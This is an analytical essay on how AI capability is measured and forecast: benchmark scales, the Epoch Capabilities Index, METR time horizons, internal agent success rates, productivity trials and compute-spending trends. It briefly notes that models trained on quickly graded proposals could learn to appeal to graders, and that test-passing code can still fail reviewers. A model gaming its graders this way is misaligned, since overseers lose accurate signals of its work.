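Alexander and the forecasters he criticises disagree about when the curve will bend, but they all treat its vertical axis as a measure of how capable the models are. In an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing axis measures capability well enough. Describing progress as "exponential", "speeding up" or reaching a "plateau" means comparing amounts of improvement, which requires a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Lewis finds no such scale for AI capability. If he is right, measuring more models on the existing scales won't show whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

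### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has equal steps, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But its zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal steps and a true zero, so multiples make sense too.

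| Scale | Everyday example | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Progress is speeding up |
| Ratio | Length, money | Capability doubles every year |

A ranking of AI models is compatible with exponential growth, linear growth and diminishing returns, because very different scores can produce the same ranking. If five models appear a year apart and everyone agrees that each is better than the last, scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 make the growth exponential, and scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 make it linear. Scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 and 1.94 make it level off near 2.

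Lewis separates the link between a score and what the test measures from the link between that and the ability people care about. Loose links are enough to rank abilities, but saying how much greater one is than another requires very tight links. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50% better. Running speed has a ratio scale and helps footballers, but a player who ran twice as fast would not be twice as good at football.

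### Benchmark percentages

Percentage scores hide differences between models near the floor and ceiling of a test. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the MMLU exam, on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and, two years later, GPT-4.1 90.2%. The drop from a 43-point gain to a 4-point gain doesn't show that progress reached a plateau, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. That puts the highest legitimate score near 93%, less than 7 points above GPT-4's.

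The same models can appear to plateau or improve rapidly, depending on the test. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest problems. Later models therefore had little room to improve on the word problems. On the contest problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 7% in June 2024, and GPT-5 reached 91% fourteen months later.

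Equal gains in the middle of a test can also represent unequal gains in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post, uses the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. A model whose score suddenly rises by 20 points has solved 60 more problems, but it may have become better at mathematics in general or just picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems needed. Lewis adds that the value of a point depends on the job. An autopilot that makes the right correction 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all its value lies in the last fraction of a percent, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be extraordinary.

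### Ratings from head-to-head results

Elo ratings in chess come closer to a true measure. The probability that player A beats player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)), where S is a player's rating, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds at any level. Converting each rating to a strength, 10^(S/400), gives a ratio scale, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent.

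This scale measures the odds of winning, which for a game is almost the same thing as being good at it. For other abilities, the two are different. If each question on a maths test counts as an opponent, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 and a pupil who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times as high, but nobody would conclude that they are 2.25 times as good at maths. Even in chess, the odds are an imperfect measure of skill. The best engines practically never lose to people, which makes their odds almost infinite, partly because they avoid the blunders that decide games between humans.

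Prediction loss, the measure behind the scaling laws, also has real units, but they don't translate into ability. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which correlates weakly with intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its intervals

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round floors and ceilings by joining easy benchmarks to hard ones. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

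score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates.

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in index points. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute.

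The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding ten points to every C and D leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scored 2.65. This means a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130, and Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless by themselves.

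Epoch AI treats the intervals on its index as meaningful, and they depend on the benchmarks' slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in score from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16, and the natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77. Dividing by the slope gives about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same rise in score counts for about 2.6 times as much on WeirdML.

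They also depend on the link function, σ, which converts scores into capability. On the logistic curve, equal multiples of the odds are equal gains, so moving from 50% to 80% is as large a step as moving from 80% to 94%. On a straight line, the second step would be less than half as large as the first. The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses the logistic curve for simplicity. It assumes that scores rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and the S-shape smooths the transitions. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues more generally that "ability" in such models is a quantity defined by the chosen formula and differs from measured accuracy.

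Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would change the details but not the broad picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. A more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. If newer benchmarks cover narrower and narrower ranges of ability, the index could show a straight line even while progress slows.

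The intervals between models' scores do change in practice when Epoch AI revises its index. An earlier edition and the 2026 list both place Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the score for OpenAI's o3 was revised from about 144.3 to 147.1, which cut the step from o3 to GPT-5 from 5.7 points to 2.9. A revision of this size is a reason to distrust short-term changes of slope, though it matters much less for a rise of 26 points over two years.

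A single number also hides specialisation. According to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The forum post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead of one, because some tests that people find trivial are hard for AI.

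### Time horizons and Lewis's test case

METR's time horizon has a true zero, and a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one. Lewis accepts this but argues that task length may be an exponential function of ability. METR's formula for a model's chance of success has the same form as the index's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Because each model attempts every task, the share of tasks it completes almost determines its horizon. Lewis plotted the logarithm of the horizon against that share and found a nearly straight line, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 points of score.

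When a model goes from completing 50% of the tasks to 70%, its horizon therefore doubles 3.3 times, becoming ten times as long. But few employers would consider an engineer who finished 70% of the tasks ten times as capable as one who finished 50%.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take, which seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult answers 7 × 8 somewhat faster than a child, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finds routine. If time does grow this way, a model whose ability rose steadily would have an exponentially growing time horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it; for example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from METR's code.

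Lewis then considers what follows from treating the horizon as a measure of capability. METR's 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this minor version change would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The table compares the same increase with the progress since GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes.

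| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 289 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |

The last two rows agree because the index and the logarithm of the horizon are nearly the same scale. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a straight-line fit between them accounted for 85% of the variation.

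The test case is weaker than it looks. Anything that doubles adds as much in its latest doubling as in its whole earlier history, and that doesn't seem absurd for the number of solar panels. The 719-minute estimate is also very uncertain, and on METR's 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Still, anyone who says that capability is exponential because the time horizon is must accept results like this one. Multiplying the horizon by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't avoid such results, since neither changes the relative size of the steps.

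### Unequal tenfold steps

If doublings of the horizon are the better unit, they should all represent similar gains. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that could take any rising shape, and fitted it to the models' successes and failures.

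The kink between 2 and 30 minutes is a nearly flat stretch of this curve, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When the two statisticians held back groups of tasks and predicted the results, the flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4.

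Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the study's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, with inaccurate labels in minutes for the GPT-4 generation. This partly supports Lewis, because the straight line on the logarithmic chart is then also a straight line in ability, as the formula defines it. It is still an assumption that equal steps on this ability scale are equal in any deeper sense.

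Tasks longer than those in the suite could bring another flat stretch or a steep one. METR's shortage of long tasks also gave its scale a ceiling for most of 2026. Near that ceiling, its estimates become very uncertain, rather than bunching together as scores do on a percentage benchmark. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon to something like 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

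### Whether the 2024 speed-up came from the tests

Epoch AI maintains that a change of slope on its index indicates faster or slower progress. If a line that has long been straight bends upward, either the models began to improve faster or each point on the index began to represent a smaller improvement.

Lewis suggests that the units may have shrunk. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest. Lewis calculates that the new benchmarks' average slope on the index is about 1.5 times that of older ones. They separate the latest models more sharply, and they may have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards whatever those models do well.

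METR's suite could have a similar divide between two kinds of task. About a quarter of its tasks are single short steps, and most of the others chain many steps. A small gain on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing a chain, so steady improvement could look faster once models had mastered the short tasks. Lewis finds that the line bends at about that point.

The main reply is that three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April test bent upwards at about the same time. Lewis answers that the three are not independent, because all of them moved from older tests to harder reasoning tests as reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope throughout. This fits both Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's, which is that recent training has not targeted the conditions WeirdML imposes.

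Some real acceleration is still the more likely explanation. Developers changed how they trained models around the time of the bend, so it has a known cause outside the tests. Lewis expects the bend would remain under a different link function, and would shrink only mildly if the index used only benchmarks older than the models it scores. Reasoning tests may also be closer to what people want from AI, in which case the newer benchmarks improved the scale. The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence, because the choice of units can change the slope by a factor of two or three.

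### Hours and money

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* rejects trend lines on most benchmarks but objects less to those for time horizons, because time horizons estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. Someone who asks how long a task a model can handle needs no general scale of capability. The exponential growth is in the length of a certain kind of software task that models can complete, whatever that implies about intelligence. However, human time is not a suitable unit in every field. When METR tried the method on video understanding, the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether models would succeed.

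Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary. Money has a true zero and equal units, and it bears directly on things people care about. A doubling of unemployment would clearly be worrying, while it is hard to say whether an index value of 300 should worry anyone. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is.

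Money is therefore useful for a different question from the one the forecasters are asking. If the price of a given level of ability falls to a fifth and customers buy ten times as much of it, revenue doubles although no model has improved. Revenue also rises when more companies adopt a model that has been on sale for a year, and it can be inflated by subsidised prices or by suppliers financing their own customers. Economic effects also lag behind ability, because companies take time to reorganise work around a new tool. Revenue can therefore grow exponentially while capability grows in a straight line, or stay flat while capability rises quickly.

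Lewis accepts that theory may one day supply a proper scale, as it did for temperature. Early thermometers used liquids that expand unevenly, so mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points until physicists had a theory of heat to correct them. AI researchers have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, and their measures produce curves with entirely different shapes. Until that changes, Lewis recommends replacing the general question with narrower ones wherever possible. For example, to judge whether AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous, one can look at recorded incidents, newly reported software flaws and the price of insurance.

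## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Lewis prefers narrower questions, such as whether AI systems can finish the work people give them. Rapid growth on a benchmark doesn't answer that question, because benchmark tasks come with exact instructions and usually a program that marks the result, and much paid work has neither. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how heavily people rely on it. Until autumn 2026, such critics had little data from real workplaces to compare the benchmark with.

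### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR time horizon and compares it with the length of task that AI completes for the developer's own staff. The staff figures for OpenAI come from its *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. Google's come from the Gemini 4 Argon card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which are short overviews of how the company designed and tested each model.

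At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research, is further off, with horizons 111 and 114 times as long. Another of Naam's charts puts the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they match each company's internal results to the models that produced them.

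Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the underlying success rates, which are the share of tasks from OpenAI's researchers that AI agents finished without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of the table apply METR's formula for success rates to the first two, treating every task in a group as having the group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

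| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's published trends. The 80% horizon barely changed. Success on the longest tasks improved by the largest multiple, so the success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and 80% reliability requires much shorter tasks. On these figures, agents have become far better at completing long tasks some of the time, but hardly more reliable on short ones.

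The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and the 50% horizon would hardly change. Researchers also gave agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate, as The Rundown AI points out.

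Success rates also depend on which tasks are counted and whether human help is allowed. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (6 September 2026) describes an AI classifier that judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long a person would have taken, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of such tasks with help allowed, twice the unassisted rate. A researcher who answers one question during a six-hour task still saves most of that time.

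### Objections to the comparison

Naam considers three objections. One is that the ECI might be the wrong basis for the projection. The relationship between the index and METR's horizon may have changed since Epoch AI first estimated it, and an error of 10 index points would change a projected horizon fourfold. But the gap can be estimated without the index. METR's measurements put the 50% horizon at about 40 hours in September, and the 80% horizon is typically a fifth of that, or 8 hours. This is about 30 times the 16 minutes in the table, so the gap is almost the same.

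A second objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what AI can do. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 25 points on the index. Anthropic's best public model led OpenAI's by 5 points in early November, and OpenAI roughly caught up within days. To account for a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would need an enormous lead on everyday work that doesn't show up on any benchmark. But outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic has published less detailed data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

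The objection about impossible tasks weakens the ratio most. METR's tasks all have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make an idea work that can't. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%, and its 80% horizon would not measure its ability. The table below recalculates the horizons from OpenAI's October figures after removing a share of impossible tasks, assuming that the share is the same for both lengths of task.

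| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | METR's 8 hours as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 29 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes | 14 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes | 6 |

Nobody has published the real share. A modest one would halve the gap, and even a large one would leave a sixfold difference.

Differences in the human times could explain more of the gap. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for consistent errors in METR's timings is far too small to explain a 30-fold gap, but the people being timed may also differ. METR mostly times professionals who have never seen the code before, and METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks from METR's code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would take, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's professionals a day or more. The 33-fold ratio therefore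 combines a real shortfall with differences in what the two sides count, and the published figures don't allow anyone to separate them.

OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR had a similar concern. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that a program can't grade and that are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

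Models also improved on the evaluation-design task. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was judged useful, which could be consistent with the higher ratings if the designs were competent but nobody needed the evaluations. The ratings are ordinal, so they don't show how fast the models improved. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

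Some of the difficulty comes from the time that expert marking takes. If an expert needs two hours to judge one evaluation design, 500 designs take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. A program can mark 500 coding attempts overnight. Researchers therefore have thousands of data points on the work that AI does best and very few on other work, and the time horizon trend is based almost entirely on the work AI does best.

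### METR's trials of developers' speed

A more direct test of usefulness is to time people doing their normal work with and without AI. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

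In METR's trial, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions and spent time reading and rejecting the rest. On METR's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers in the trial knew their large projects well, so they had the least to gain from a tool without that knowledge, and the result may not apply to beginners or unfamiliar code.

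METR started a second trial later in 2025 with a larger group. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more). By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they were not submitting tasks they didn't want to do without it. This probably excluded the tasks where AI helped most. In February 2026 METR announced that it would redesign the experiment.

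The returning developers' measured change, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is weak evidence of a trend because of the selection of tasks and the wide intervals. Both trials also predate the models of late 2026, whose horizons on METR's benchmark are dozens of times longer. The first trial is still good evidence that developers' own reports of time saved can be wrong by about 40 percentage points. Surveys in which workers say AI saves them several hours a week deserve the same caution.

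### Work that a program can check

The usual explanation for this unevenness is reinforcement learning (RL), which needs a score for every attempt. A program that runs the code or checks the final answer can score millions of attempts quickly and consistently. Proposals for new research directions can't be scored this way because their value may not be known for years, and a model trained on quick guesses would learn to write proposals that appeal to the people guessing.

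A checker also helps when the model is in use. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each try needs about 70 tries for a better-than-even chance of at least one correct result. If it can test its own work, it can pick out a correct result. Otherwise, the user has to look through the attempts to find one.

The time spent checking also affects how much time a person saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 45 minutes, and the researcher starts from scratch if the attempt failed. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, delegating takes 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the task alone. At the October rate of 46%, it takes 2.37 hours, a saving of 21%. If a program did the checking, even the March rate would have saved 23% of the time. A model can therefore improve for a long while before it saves someone any time, then quickly become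 useful, at a point that depends on how long checking takes.

Evidence that checkability is the cause is mixed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes some consensus that language models are bad at tasks that are hard to verify, but calls it an open question whether they are improving. Its example from ordinary programming is a METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project, so a model can pass the checkable part of a task and fail the rest.

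*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether models do better than human times predict on tasks in METR's suite with traits that ought to suit them. Only one trait in the wider set, whether a task could be done with known approaches, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant. This is weaker evidence against this unevenness than it seems, because every task in the suite can be marked automatically, so the test couldn't compare these tasks with ones that can't be. The post concludes that the unevenness is real and might be more noticeable outside the suite.

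OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits the explanation less well. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to check on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Inference code is quite easy to test, because a program can measure whether its output is right and how fast it runs. Its difficulty seems to come from its complexity and from how much an engineer has to know about the surrounding system. At a 25% success rate, the researcher in the example above would save nothing by delegating.

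OpenAI's researchers show a similar pattern in the work they give to agents. According to the company's September post, their use of agents grew between January and August in every category of research work, from writing code to monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November post still criticised the agents' research judgment, although one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

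### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the field where checkable work and real work overlap most. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), reports that it is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten lines a minute, a person would need about 14 working years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

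The proof is strong evidence that gains on checkable tasks can carry over beyond benchmarks. Mathematicians had wanted the result for 167 years, and METR's scale can't measure it because there is no human completion time to compare it with. The problem had everything that RL and repeated attempts need, including an exact statement of the goal and a program that accepts only a correct solution. Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work, so the proof isn't evidence that a model can choose a problem and a strategy by itself.

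OpenAI's releases in the same field show how much the checker contributes. On 6 October the company published mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made more corrections later in the month. A checker like Lean rejects a proof with a sign error once someone writes out the full argument, but in most other work people have to find such mistakes themselves.

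## Whether more spending, better methods and AI-run research can offset diminishing returns

Gains on checkable tasks will continue only while developers keep multiplying the inputs to their models, since under logarithmic returns steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. Bigger budgets and better methods have supplied most of that growth so far. The two sides disagree about how long this can last, and about whether AI systems that do research could keep inputs growing once budgets stop rising.

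### What effective compute consists of

Forecasters combine the inputs into a quantity called effective compute. It is the compute a developer uses, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much further each unit of compute goes with current methods than with older ones. The compute itself depends on the budget and on what a dollar buys, so

effective compute = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

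Under logarithmic returns, capability follows the logarithm of this product, and the contributions of the factors add up.

| Factor | Growth per year | Factors of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15.6× | 1.19 |

On these figures, spending accounts for about 45% of the growth, hardware for 15% and methods for 40%. The growth rates for spending and hardware come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. Together they imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly (90% interval of four- to sixfold).

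Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than money or chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, lists three similar estimates of how fast it improves. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from falling prices, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition.

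The price of a fixed level of ability falls faster than any of these figures. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the rate varied widely by task. Better hardware and methods together would cut costs 4.5-fold a year, just below Epoch AI's more recent estimate of a five- to tenfold yearly fall. Thinner profit margins and small models trained to imitate large ones could each explain some of the difference. The hardware figure may also be too low for current uses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

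Lower prices have not reduced total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it becomes cheaper that total spending on it rises.

### If spending stops growing

The growth rates can be used to estimate how much progress would slow if budgets levelled off. The table assumes that effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year, and that this growth raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by 14 points a year and doubles METR's time horizon every four months. It also assumes that both rates are proportional to the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute.

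| Scenario | Effective compute per year | Index points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 15.6× | 14 | 4 months |
| Spending is flat, hardware and methods keep improving | 4.5× | 7.6 | 7 months |
| Spending is flat, and methods slow down in step with compute | 1.9× | 3.4 | 17 months |
| Spending is flat, and only hardware improves | 1.5× | 2.0 | 28 months |

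If methods kept improving at the present rate, flat spending would only return the time horizon to doubling every seven months, as it originally did. If methods slow down in step with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, both would drop to about a quarter of their present rate, and progress would be about four times slower. Nesov's guess of a threefold slowdown lies between the two.

The slowdown would be gradual. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to its existing ones, so its total compute would keep growing quickly for a few years. The table also leaves out inference compute, which has contributed to recent gains and can be increased without larger training runs.

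### Chips, power and data

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for leading models is growing about fivefold a year, so the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training runs about doubles each year. If the largest run used 5% of the chips today, at these rates the largest run would need all of them in a little over four years. Leading developers still have some room to increase their share, because most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's estimates. In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

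Electricity and construction limit how many chips a company can use in one place. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year. To increase training compute fivefold a year, companies would therefore have to train across several sites, train for longer or use a larger share of a site for each run. Epoch AI still thinks the trends it tracks will probably continue through 2030.

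The supply of text also limits pretraining. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who multiplies compute by five each year should multiply the text by the square root of five, about 2.2. Starting from the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, this growth implies 35 trillion tokens in 2026 and 875 trillion in 2030. People do not write new text anywhere near that fast. RL needs much less text because the model produces its own attempts, but it needs tasks that can be scored reliably. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress in mathematics and programming less than in fields where software cannot check the answers.

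### Who pays for the next tenfold increase

Steady progress quickly becomes expensive when returns are logarithmic. If the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold a year, the same yearly gain costs about 43 times as much after three years.

If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing at its recent rate, it will soon reach the limits of the economy. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would raise that annual rate to about $160 billion, then $640 billion, then $2.6 trillion. Axios put the expected capital spending of all the largest cloud companies combined at nearly $700 billion in 2026, and even that would not meet the full demand for compute.

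Their spending has grown much more slowly than the cost of leading training runs. By Epoch AI's count, it quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also says worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so chip production could speed up only with dramatic economic changes.

Customers pay for part of this spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a flywheel in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. Investors can let spending grow faster than revenue for a while, but they can pull back quickly. In April 2026 Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares. A funding shortage could slow AI progress even if the relationship between compute and model performance did not change.

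### The slowdown that forecasters expected in 2026

Some forecasters expected progress to slow before any of these limits applied. Early in 2026 they argued that RL had produced the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 while it was still cheap to scale. Once RL takes a large share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget. They expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027.

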